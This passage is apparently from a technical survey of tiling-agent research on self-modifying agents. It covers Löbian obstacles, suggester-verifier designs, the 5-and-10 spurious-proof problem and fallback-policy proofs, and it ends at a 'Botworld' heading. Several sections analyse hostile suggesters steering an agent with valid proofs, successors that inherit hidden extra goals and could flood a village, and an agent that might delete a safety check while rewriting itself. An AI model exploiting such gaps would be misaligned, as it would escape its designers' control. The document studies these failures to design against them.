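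Weaver's alternative is to change G so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as an acceptable outcome. This is close to "∅ or G" but requires more of the successor. An agent that never begins its search leaves the registers untouched, which satisfies ∅ but not the amended goal. The amendment works for a list of nine pairs, but it is much less useful when the successor searches through all the proofs in T, because there are infinitely many and a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end.

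Weaver also had to justify the step from the successor proving a statement to that statement being true. He did so by weakening what the agents prove about G. His formal system has a predicate, "assertible", that applies to a sentence if it has a perfect rational justification. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system has no general principle that assertible sentences are true. It does have the converse principle, that if a sentence holds, it is assertible.

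Since assertibility can be applied to itself, a sentence can be assertible, or it can be assertible that it is assertible, and so on through any number of layers. The parent must prove that its action makes G assertible with κ₁ layers, and the successor must prove the same with κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The parent then reasons as follows:

1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor will take some action b.
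2. The successor takes b only if it is provable that b makes G assertible with κ₂ layers.
3. Whatever is provable is assertible. So it is assertible that b makes G assertible with κ₂ layers.
4. The successor does take b, so it is also assertible that it takes b.
5. By combining lines 3 and 4, the parent concludes that it is assertible that G is assertible with κ₂ layers. That makes κ₂ + 1 layers in all, which is κ₁.

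Each generation uses up one layer. For the chain to go on forever, the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … must fall by one each time without reaching zero, which no sequence of ordinary whole numbers can do. Weaver's axioms for them are still consistent, because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite selection of the axioms, and any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many. He calls the resulting system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks it unlikely that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

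Weaver's parent agent proves more about the successor than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's does, since it knows that the successor will act. But it proves less about the goal, because it proves only that G is assertible through an unspecified number of layers, not G itself. How useful that is depends on whether the system can prove that false sentences are assertible. Weaver shows that an arithmetical version of the system cannot prove this of any false sentence of arithmetic, through any number of layers, if the underlying theory is sound. He assumes that a similar result holds for the version his agents use.

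### Suggestions from people nobody trusts

Under the "∅ or G" rule, an agent can take suggestions from anyone. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of human suggesters whom the agent has no reason to trust. Some might be careless with arithmetic, and others might enjoy seeing the agent lose $1000. The agent checks each suggestion before it writes anything, so the suggesters' motives don't affect what it accepts.

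| Suggestion | Sum | Product | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 15 | Leaves the registers alone | $0 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 12 | Leaves the registers alone | $0 |
| No suggestion | – | – | Leaves the registers alone | $0 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 12 | Writes the numbers | $20 |

A hostile suggester can keep the agent from gaining $20 by offering wrong answers or keeping quiet, but it cannot make the agent lose $1000. At worst it causes inaction, which the designers assume does no harm.

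The agent has to check the whole action before beginning it. An agent that wrote 2 in one register and then waited for a proof about the other would already have given up the default outcome. If the proof never came, it would owe $1000.

The protection also depends on the agent requiring proofs rather than estimates. A valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, and leaving out a relevant fact cannot make an invalid proof valid. An estimate of an action's average payoff can change completely when new facts come in, so a suggester could mislead an agent that relied on estimates just by withholding bad news.

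In exchange, the suggester has to hand over the proof, or at least something the agent can check. Weaver considers an assistant that works in the same theory as its employer and only reports that it has proved a sentence. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the employer can't act on the report alone and has to check the proof line by line, which is infeasible if the proof is astronomically long. Weaver's remedy is to let the assertibility of a sentence license any action that the sentence itself would license. The report is then enough, because the employer can prove that whatever is provable is assertible. But this simple version works only for an assistant that proves theorems and leaves all the acting to its employer. For self-modification, Weaver suggests, this limitation could mean restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

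"At worst inaction" holds only if G covers everything the designers care about. It does in the register puzzle, because all correct answers are worth the same $20. In the sluice gate example, suppose G is a water level below the five-meter mark by morning. A hostile suggester could propose opening the gate fully, which would flood the village downstream, and attach a valid proof that the level will fall below the mark. The verifier would accept it. A gentler setting might also have met the goal, but the rule does not require the agent to look for one.

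### Barnacles

A suggester has still more room when it proposes a successor instead of a pair of numbers. The parent has to prove that the successor's actions will lead to ∅ or G, but it doesn't have to prove that G is all the successor wants. Let H be some further demand, and consider a successor that takes an action only after proving that it leads to

∅ ∨ (G ∧ H).

Whenever G and H both hold, G holds. So the parent can derive line 9 for this successor just as it did for a faithful copy of itself, and it may build either one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the barnacle problem, after the shellfish that collect on ships' hulls.

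Some barnacles are harmless. If H requires the larger number to go in the first register, the successor will write 6 and 2 and collect the $20. But if H requires the first number to be odd, no correct answer will satisfy it, and the successor will never write anything. The parent's rule gives it no reason to distinguish between these two successors, and it may be unable to do so if it has not solved the puzzle.

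Barnacles are also easier to add than to remove. The successor with the demand H may build only agents that it can prove will lead to ∅ or to both G and H. Its successors must therefore respect H, and they may add demands that bind all later agents. Over many generations, the demands can accumulate until no action meets them all. The only possible outcome is then ∅, even though every agent had a valid proof that its successor was acceptable.

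An agent with barnacles still can't sacrifice G for H, because any action that disturbs the default outcome must achieve both. In the register example, H can cost at most the $20. The danger is greater where H affects things that G leaves out. Suppose a successor at the reservoir aims to get the water below the mark (G) and also to empty the village (H). It could lower the water by flooding the village, and its parent's proof that the outcome would be ∅ or G would still be correct.

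The designers could require every successor to have exactly the same goal as its parent, but they would have to add that requirement, since the rule itself concerns only outcomes. An agent that ranked its options would at least have a reason to refuse an added demand that made the outcome worse by its own standards. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that rank options by expected utility, and prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent to a change that doesn't make the outcome worse, such as an added demand about which register holds the larger number.

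## Fixed thresholds, improvement on the default, and false comparisons (2013)

Under the "∅ or G" rule, an outcome either achieves the goal or doesn't, so the agent cannot tell a good plan from a slightly better one. But most goals can be achieved to different degrees. A flood can ruin one house or a whole village, and an agent that cares about the difference has to compare the value of outcomes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three rules for doing so: maximizing, satisficing with a fixed threshold, and meliorizing (improving on the default).

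In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein observes that realistic agents usually can't find the best action, much less prove that it is the best. They can instead look for an action that meets a fixed threshold or one that improves on the default. Fallenstein also shows that the obvious way to write the second rule, called meliorizing, can lead an agent to abandon a good default because of a valid proof.

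### Good enough, or better than nothing

In one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's examples, the threshold is an expected utility of 2 × 10^15. The agent considers an action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10^16, a 60% chance of one worth 0, and a 10% chance of one worth −10^16. The expected utility is

0.3 × 10^16 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^15,

which just meets the threshold, so the agent may act. It may do so even if a few more minutes of searching would have turned up an action certain to be worth 10^16. If the chance of success were 29% and the chance of disaster 11%, the expected utility would be 1.8 × 10^15. The agent would then have to take its default, however bad that was. The designers must therefore pick a threshold before they know what the agent will be able to achieve. If they set it too low, the agent settles for poor actions, and if they set it too high, the agent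 never leaves its default.

A meliorizing rule adapts to the circumstances. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill all 7 billion people on Earth, and the default is to do nothing. The rule allows a plan that saves 1,000 people because it improves on the default. An agent with a threshold of a million survivors would reject that plan and let the 1,000 die. But the meliorizing agent may carry out the plan when a far better one is still possible.

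One reply is that waiting may be worth more. If the default is to keep looking, the agent must weigh the 1,000 lives against any better plan it might still find, and even a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is worth 7,000 lives on average. This is Schmidhuber's optimality argument, and it has the same drawback. Even if the agent would find nothing better, it can carry out the small plan only after proving that waiting would save no more than 1,000 people. It might be able to prove this in the last minutes before impact, when there is no time left for anything else, but probably not much earlier.

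A suggester that knows more than the agent can also exploit the agent's use of expected utilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine a threshold of $20 and an action worth either $50 or $10, depending on a coin that the agent hasn't seen. With a fair coin the action is worth $30 on average (the paper misprints this as $25), so it passes. But a suggester that has seen the coin can propose the action only when it will pay $10. The agent calculates correctly, accepts, and gets $10 every time. A meliorizing agent with a default worth exactly $20 would do the same and end up with $10 less than its default.

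The agent could treat the suggestion itself as evidence about the coin, but it would need to know how the suggester chooses what to propose, and the verifier was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. Fallenstein and Soares rule out the problem by assuming that the suggester is a deterministic algorithm whose only input is the agent's own observation, so it cannot have seen a coin that the agent has not.

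### What each rule has to prove

| Rule | About the proposed action | About the default |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | A lower bound on its value | An upper bound on its value, and on the value of every other action |
| Fixed threshold | A lower bound on its value | Nothing |
| "∅ or G" | That it leads to ∅ or G | What inaction leads to, but not what that is worth |
| Meliorizing | A lower bound on its value | An upper bound on its value |

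The "nothing" in the second row applies to an agent that acts alone. A fixed-threshold rule is the simplest 2013 rule with "the utility is at least 20" in place of G, so it has the same gap. A parent cannot approve a successor that might find nothing to do unless the default reaches the threshold. In the register puzzle, where untouched registers pay $0, a threshold of $20 excludes such a successor and a threshold of $0 admits it. With a threshold of $0, the rule is in effect a meliorizing rule whose designers have calculated the default's value in advance.

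A meliorizing agent can also prove the comparison directly, for example by showing that a plan saves everyone the default would save and one more person. But it must still prove that the default's value is not too high. The Gödel machine gets stuck because it cannot find such a proof, while the agent in Fallenstein's note finds one too easily.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Its default is to take the $10. Under a meliorizing rule, it may take the $5 only after proving that doing so is worth more, and we would expect it never to find such a proof.

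The rule still has to say what "worth more" means. Write Do(5) and Do(10) for the two actions and U for the amount the agent gets. The natural choice, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's notation, is to require proofs of

Do(5) → U = m and Do(10) → U = n

for some numbers m and n, with m greater than n.

The problem comes from how logic defines the arrow. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. If the agent takes the $5, then Do(10) is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $1" is vacuously true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars." Suppose the agent has proved that taking the $5 bill would bring it $5 and that taking the $10 bill would bring it $1. Its rule permits it to take the $5, and doing so makes both sentences true.

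This is the 5-and-10 problem. Even if the theory is sound and the verifier has checked a valid proof, the agent ends up with half of what its default would have given it. The theorem is true only because the agent won't take the default, so it doesn't measure the default's value. The usual argument that a meliorizing agent never does worse than its default therefore fails here.

Researchers first found the problem in agents that maximize. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev had modeled agents that prove a payoff for every available action and then take the action with the highest payoff. His models were a formal version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent evaluates what would follow if its program produced each possible output. Real agents can't maximize, but Fallenstein shows that the problem also occurs in more realistic designs as soon as an agent compares its action with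 a default.

This problem is more serious for a cautious design than the loss of $5 suggests. At the reservoir, the default of leaving the gate alone is supposed to keep the agent from doing damage. But the agent might find a spurious proof that the dam will burst if the gate stays shut, and it would then open the gate and flood the village. No observation would refute the theorem, because the gate did not stay shut.

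### Building the spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use Löb's theorem to show that an agent of this kind will actually find such a proof if it searches for long enough.

The agent's program looks through proofs in a theory T for a pair of statements of the form above, with m greater than n. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The world's program pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. T has access to the text of both programs. Let P be the sentence

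(Do(5) → U = 5) and (Do(10) → U = 1).

1. Suppose □P, meaning that T proves P.
2. Then the agent's search finds either this proof or some other proof that satisfies its rule. In both cases it takes the $5, so Do(5) is true.
3. By the world's program, an agent that takes the $5 gets $5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The agent takes only one bill, so Do(10) is false. The second half of P is therefore vacuously true.
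5. Lines 1 to 4 use nothing except the two programs, so T can carry out the same reasoning. Hence T ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

T can prove the implication at line 5 because a proof of P would cause the agent to act in a way that makes P true. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P. The Löbian obstacle arises because T normally can't prove implications of this kind.

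Further thought doesn't correct the mistake. Experience doesn't either, because an agent that always takes the $5 never sees the result of taking the $10.

### How long and in what order the agent searches

Line 2 goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds one", which requires assumptions about the search. An agent that limits the length of proofs it considers might stop too soon. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is large enough. With a very short limit, the agent finds no proof, falls back on its default and gets the $10, so a meliorizing agent can do better in this problem by searching less.

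The search order makes no difference to this agent, because only one kind of proof can make it act. It may find the true comparison, $5 against $10, but that doesn't allow it to act, so it keeps searching.

The order of proofs does matter for an agent that acts on the first comparison it finds, whichever bill that favors. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10, because the true payoffs can be proved from the world's program in a few lines. This safeguard is weak because the program might run a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A natural proof would then have to follow the calculation and become longer, while a spurious proof could ignore that branch of the program and stay about the same length, so the agent might find the spurious proof first. Slepnev (2012) adds in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that if the long calculation ended with a payment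 of $0, the agent might make the correct choice and take the other bill, but only because it found a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, goes through a similar derivation for agents that prove a payoff for every action, and marks the steps that require the agent to know its own search order. For example, the agent must know that if T proves that the $10 bill would bring $0, it will find that proof before any proof of a different payoff for the same bill. These steps can't always be available, because the agent could then prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and T would be inconsistent.

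A hostile program can get an agent to take a worse action by choosing which proof to search for. In Slepnev's example, the agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts if the proof shows that one action is best. The other program searches through all possible proofs for a proof that the worse action yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If this statement is provable, the program will find a proof and give it to the agent, which will then take the worse action and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the search will end. The argument needs no assumption about the proof's length because the search has no length limit.

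Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these models with Slepnev, argued in a comment on *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* that the danger arises because the searching program ignores natural proofs and accepts only a spurious one, and because the agent acts on whatever it receives. A meliorizing rule has the first feature whenever the default really is the best action. Any proof that satisfies the rule must then be spurious, so even an honest suggester that keeps looking for something to propose is in effect looking for a spurious proof.

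Checking proofs therefore protects the agent much less than it did under the "∅ or G" rule, where a hostile suggester could at worst keep the agent idle. Here the suggester can use a valid proof to steer the agent away from a good default.

### Why a fixed threshold escapes

An agent with a threshold of $7 takes an action a only if it has proved Do(a) → U ≥ 7. It then takes a, so the "if" part of the only sentence it relies on is true. If T proved that taking the $5 brings at least $7, the agent could act on this proof and get $5, which would refute the theorem. A sound theory cannot prove anything the agent could refute this way.

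The threshold rule relies only on theorems about the bill that the agent takes, so acting on a bad theorem exposes the error. The meliorizing rule also relies on theorems about the bill that the agent leaves behind, and acting on a bad theorem of that kind makes it true. The "∅ or G" rule is safe for the same reason as the threshold, since it too concerns only the action the agent takes.

The drawback of this safety is that the threshold agent doesn't distinguish between outcomes above its threshold. With a threshold of $7 it has to take the $10, but with a threshold of $4 it may take either bill, depending on which proof it finds first. With a threshold of $12 it can prove nothing useful and takes its default.

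### Playing chicken

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes a remedy that he developed with Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether T proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

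The extra step blocks the spurious proof. From the world's program, T proves that taking the $10 bill brings $10. If T also proved that taking it brings $1, T would prove that the agent does not take the $10 bill, since the payoff can't be both. On finding such a proof, the agent would take an action that T had proved it would not take, so T would have proved a falsehood. If T is sound, this cannot happen, so no proof favors the $5 bill and the agent keeps to its default.

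Benson-Tilsen proves that nothing else is certain to work for one simple class of agents. These agents have a finite list of actions. For each action, they test the possible payoffs one by one, in an order they know, and record the first payoff that T proves would follow. If T proves that the agent won't take an action, then T vacuously proves that every possible payoff would follow from it, so the agent records whichever payoff it tests first.

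Suppose the agent tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record $0 for that bill and so not take it. By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent won't take the $10. Now suppose the agent tests the highest possible payoff first for both bills. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record the highest possible payoff for that bill, and it would take the $10 (if it settles ties in favor of the $10). A sound theory therefore contains no such proof. Testing the best payoff first for every action works like playing chicken, and no other order guarantees the best choice in every world of this kind.

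The guarantee requires the agent to know that no proof of any length shows it avoiding an action, so Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program ever stops. A real agent would have to stop searching at some proof length, and nothing in the problem determines what that length should be.

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that rewrites itself would keep the extra step, and finds it unsatisfying that the agent should deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. If T is sound, the step never triggers, so deleting it could easily look like a harmless simplification.

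The trick also doesn't help when the agent reasons about a different program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that tests the best outcomes first, and apply it to a program that always outputs "Low". The possible outputs High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. T proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that Med would lead to the outcome worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it reports that Med is the best choice. A parent that used this procedure to assess a simple successor's options could make the same mistake, because it can often prove what the successor will do.

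Playing chicken also leaves open what a sensible comparison would be. With the step in place, T can prove that the agent takes the $10 unless the step is triggered. So in the hypothetical case where the agent takes the $5, T has falsely proved that it won't. This is harmless when the payoff is printed on the bill. But if an action's value depends on a successor that checks proofs in T, the agent is evaluating that action in a case where T proves falsehoods and the successor may act on them.

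### Making the action an input

The other main remedy is to keep the agent's program out of the comparison. The target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), contains no statement about what the agent does. The designers define the function EU beforehand, with the action as one of its inputs. For the two bills, its values are 5 and 10 whichever bill the agent takes. The claim that the $10 bill is worth 1 is therefore false, and a sound theory cannot prove it. The agent needs no oracle or extra step, and the 2014 proof about successors uses the same function.

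Soares shows how to obtain such a function from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let A be the node for the agent's action and O the node for its observation. The target theorem is then

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

Here E is the expected value, and do(A := a) is an intervention. To evaluate it, one cuts the arrows that lead into A, sets A to a, and works out the effects further along the arrows. The agent's program normally determines A, but after the cut, what it would have chosen doesn't matter. With ordinary conditional probability, by contrast, if the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is 0, so calculating the average payoff given that it takes the $10 means dividing 0 by 0.

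These definitions give the right answer once someone has supplied the function or the graph. Demski and Garrabrant object that supplying it is "most of the work", because the designers must first divide the world into an agent and everything else. An accurate description of a computer contains many transistors but no single node labeled "action". Soares and Fallenstein add that the boundary becomes harder to draw when an agent spreads itself over several machines, as a self-modifying agent might well do.

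Copies of the agent cause a more concrete failure. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Now give both programs a meliorizing rule with cooperation as the default. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. An intervention on one program's action leaves p unchanged, so the values are:

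- Cooperate: 2p.
- Defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, and both the program and its copy can easily prove this. Both therefore leave the default and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if neither had found a proof. Many decision theorists consider defection rational here, since neither program can influence the other. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because two identical programs cannot choose differently. On either view, a designer who installed the rule on both machines to guarantee a result no worse than the default would not get one.

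One could instead define EU so that a change in the agent's output changes the output of every copy. The designers would then need a way to recognize a copy, perhaps one written in another programming language, and to handle an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory method. The arrow that causes the 5-and-10 problem does help with finding copies, because an agent that reasons from "my program outputs 10" can discover by proof where else that program is running, without anyone having to point out the copies. Benson-Tilsen notes that one could avoid spurious proofs in simple worlds by asking what payoff other programs would get in the agent's place, but keeps the riskier formulation because it is closer to how such an agent would recognize its copies.

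### Leaving some uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that it helps much to suggest, as people often do, that real agents are never quite sure what they will do because hardware can fail. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still go through the spurious reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't make the comparison reasonable. They describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because an agent with damaged circuits would do other harmful things too. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning is wrong.

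The agent could also occasionally take each action at random to learn what it leads to. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will do so, and even then it learns only what happens when it takes the action unexpectedly. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might get away with a single random theft, but an employer who can read the applicant's character won't hire someone who steals as a policy. Random trials also conflict with a rule that forbids any departure from the default without a proof. If the default is there to prevent a disaster, a single trial could cause it.

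More recent work on agents that learn about a world containing themselves still needs an added assumption here. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action it has no chance of taking infers that it must be in a universe other than the actual one. Its predictions about that universe depend on which universes the model allows and their prior probabilities.

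## Fallback policies and the proof that a successor is acceptable (2014)

An agent can avoid false comparisons if its designers give it an expected-utility function that takes the action as an input. Fallenstein and Soares used such a function for their 2014 agent, which may leave its default only for something at least as good. They asked whether this agent can build a successor that follows the same rule, and proved that it can under three conditions. One condition requires the parent to compare its own default with the one it is about to give its successor.

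### The agent

The model simplifies a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat an agent as part of its environment, so that outside forces can interfere with its workings. Fallenstein and Soares look at a single decision. The agent makes one observation o, from a finite set O, and then takes one action a, from a finite set A. A policy is a function from O to A. The agent has a suggester σ, a fallback policy π_fb and a verifier that accepts proofs in a formal theory T, such as ZFC. Its expected-utility function EU takes values from 0 to 1. EU counts everything that happens after an action, including what any successor does, so it holds nearly all of the agent's information about the world. Fallenstein and Soares write sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) for the resulting policy, where "sv" stands for suggester and verifier. As before, the agent takes a suggested action a only with a valid proof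 in T of the target theorem,

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)),

and otherwise takes π_fb(o).

Call the whole policy π. If T is sound, the agent never does worse than its default, so for every observation o,

EU(o, π(o)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

This guarantee covers only the values that EU assigns. If the designers have misjudged how fast the river rises, the agent can open the sluice gate based on a valid proof about EU and still flood the village.

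### Three conditions on the successor

Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering an action a that installs a successor. The successor has its own suggester σ′, fallback policy π′_fb, expected-utility function EU′ and theory T′. Its policy is π′ = sv_T′(EU′, σ′, π′_fb).

The parent doesn't know what the successor will observe, so the model includes a probability P′(o′) for each observation o′. It also includes a probability P′(∗) that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way, and the expected utility in that case is EU′_∗. Fallenstein and Soares describe this case as a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its environment. At the reservoir, it could happen if lightning struck the controller halfway through the rewrite.

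**Installation.** The parent must prove in T that action a really does install the successor, so that the value of a is the average of what follows:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over all observations o′. Each term contains π′(o′), the action the successor will take, but the parent can prove the equation without knowing which action that is.

**Fallback.** The parent must prove in T that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one:

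P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

The left side is the action's value assuming the successor takes its default after every observation, whether or not it actually would. We can call this the successor's guaranteed value.

**Trust.** The parent must be able to prove in T that the successor's theorems are true. For every formula φ(n), T proves

for every n, □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n).

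Since O and A are finite, we can number the observation-action pairs, so the condition also covers statements about those pairs.

None of the conditions mentions the successor's suggester σ′. The parent doesn't have to show that σ′ is clever, honest or even working.

### The proof

Write φ(o′, a′) for the successor's target theorem, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)). The parent can carry out each of these steps in T.

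1. Take any observation o′. By the successor's source code, either its verifier has checked a proof of φ(o′, a′) for the action a′ that it takes, or it takes its default. So either □_T′ φ(o′, π′(o′)), or π′(o′) = π′_fb(o′).
2. If □_T′ φ(o′, π′(o′)), then φ(o′, π′(o′)) is true, by the trust condition.
3. If π′(o′) = π′_fb(o′), then φ(o′, π′(o′)) compares a number with itself, so it is true again.
4. Therefore, for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).
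5. Multiply both sides by P′(o′), which is never negative, add up the results over all o′, and add P′(∗) × EU′_∗ to each side. This gives

 P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).

6. By the installation condition, the left side of line 5 is EU(o, a).
7. By the fallback condition, the right side of line 5 is at least EU(o, π_fb(o)).
8. Therefore EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

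Line 8 is the parent's own target theorem, so the parent may build the successor.

Lines 1 to 4 repeat the argument that the designers used to convince themselves that the parent was safe, which is what Fallenstein and Soares wanted. The Löbian obstacle affects only line 2. If the parent and successor used the same theory, the trust condition could hold for φ only if T already proved that no action is worse than the new default. That would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy, so T and T′ have to differ.

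If the successor can also meet the conditions, it can build its own successor by the same eight lines. The default can then rise from one agent to the next but never fall. Suppose a parent whose default is worth 0.5 installs a successor whose default is worth 0.6 after any observation. The successor can accept only actions that are provably worth at least 0.6, including building further agents. The rule doesn't require an agent to raise the default, so a parent may keep handing down one exactly as good as its own.

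Successors can still pick up barnacles. If a successor acts only after proving both φ(o′, a′) and some extra demand H, it has still proved φ(o′, a′), so line 1 holds for it too. In the worst case, H blocks every action and the successor always takes its default. Under the "∅ or G" rule, that could have been very bad because no agent ever checked the value of ∅, but here the parent has checked what the default is worth.

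### Guaranteed value and actual value

Suppose the parent's default at the reservoir is to leave the gate alone, which is worth 0.5. The parent considers installing a new controller whose default is to open the gate halfway. The new controller will find the river either rising or falling, with equal probability, and its default is worth 0.6 in either case. If the installation fails, the gate jams open and the village floods, which is worth 0.

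Suppose also that the new controller has an excellent suggester, but the parent doesn't know this or what the controller will do. If the river is rising, the controller will find an action worth 0.9, with a proof. If the river is falling, it will find nothing and take its default.

With a 10% chance of failure, the two observations have a probability of 0.45 each. The guaranteed value is

0.1 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.54.

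This is more than 0.5, so the fallback condition holds and the parent may install the controller. With a 20% chance of failure, each observation has a probability of 0.4, and the guaranteed value is

0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The fallback condition now fails. But the controller would really have been worth

0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6,

so the parent turns down an improvement of 0.1.

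| Chance of failure | Guaranteed value | Actual value | Value of the old default | May the parent install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |

The parent accepts the controller up to a failure rate of one in six, where 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Based on actual value, it should have accepted a failure rate of up to one in three.

The parent could also prove the target theorem without the fallback condition, by simulating the new suggester and discovering the action worth 0.9 for itself. A weaker result would be enough. With a 20% chance of failure, the parent need only prove that the controller will do something worth at least 0.65 when the river is rising, since 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5. But by the Vingean principle, the parent should not have to predict what a cleverer reasoner will find.

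Changing something the parent can already reason about is usually easier. A slightly better default for the new controller, worth 0.625, would raise the guaranteed value to 0.5. So would a safer failure, such as the gate jamming nearly shut instead of open. If that outcome were worth 0.1, the failure term would add the missing 0.02.

The rule therefore selects successors for their defaults and for how safely they fail. The parent may have to reject a highly capable controller with a poor default in favor of a weak one whose default is slightly better. A controller whose suggester always returns an error passes the same test as the one in the example.

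The comparison also needs an upper bound on the value of the old default, just as the Gödel machine's did. If the parent could prove only that leaving the gate alone was worth at most 0.55, the general proof would fail even with a 10% chance of failure, because 0.54 is below that bound. The agent avoids the Gödel machine's problem only when its default is simple enough to evaluate, as a fixed gate setting might be.

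### Successors in a causal graph

The 2014 proof takes EU, EU′ and the probabilities as given. Soares gave a way to define them in his report on causal graphs, dated May 2014 and released by MIRI that December. In such a graph, arrows run from the agent's node A to whatever the agent affects. The agent can build a successor if one of these arrows leads to another agent node, A′, with its own observation node, O′.

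Besides the intervention on the agent's own action, Soares uses a second one, do(A′ := π′_fb(O′)), to evaluate the successor's default. This cuts the arrow from A to A′, through which the parent programs the successor, and replaces whatever the successor would have done with the default. The parent's action keeps its other effects, so if building the new controller used up the reservoir's emergency fuel, the fuel is still gone. The guaranteed value is therefore well defined even though the successor may never take its default action.

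Soares first proves the result for a parent with complete control over the successor. The parent must show that, if it takes action a, node A′ will behave like π′ with probability 1:

P[A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)] = 1.

In most realistic settings this is too much to ask, since cosmic rays, hardware faults or rival agents may spoil the attempt. Soares therefore replaces this requirement and the original fallback condition with a single condition that allows for failure. Write p for the probability that the installation fails, and F for the expected utility if it does. Given o and action a, the parent must prove

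p × F + (1 − p) × E[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

For the controller at the reservoir, this is the same sum as before, and it gives 0.54 or 0.48.

The condition works as intended only if the cause of the failure has no other effect on the outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a storm that would both ruin the installation and flood the village, whatever the controller did. Without the storm, the new default is worth 0.6, so the guaranteed value should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But the intervention puts the default in place whether or not the storm comes, so its average value is already 0.54. Multiplying by 0.9 again counts the storm twice and gives 0.486. The parent would then fail the condition and need some other proof to install a good controller.

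The error can also go the other way. If installations tend to fail in good weather, the condition could hold for a controller worse than the old default. The agent would still be safe, because its verifier checks the target theorem itself, and a sound theory cannot prove a false inequality. But Soares's derivation of the target theorem would fail at the step that splits the expected utility into the cases of success and failure. Calculating the value of the default given that the installation has succeeded fixes this.

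Soares does this when he translates his result back into the notation of the earlier paper, but the translation contains a slip. It defines P′(o′) as the probability of o′ given success, when it should be the probability that the installation succeeds and the successor then observes o′. With a 20% chance of failure, the three probabilities would then be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2. The guaranteed value would be 0.6 instead of 0.48, and the parent would appear to have grounds for installing the controller.

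The report's wording is also stricter than its formula. Soares writes that the agent must prove that an action yields "more expected utility" than the fallback policy, but his formula has ≥, as in the earlier paper. The formula is right, because a successor that takes its default only matches that default, so the agent can prove only that the successor will do at least as well.

### Botworld

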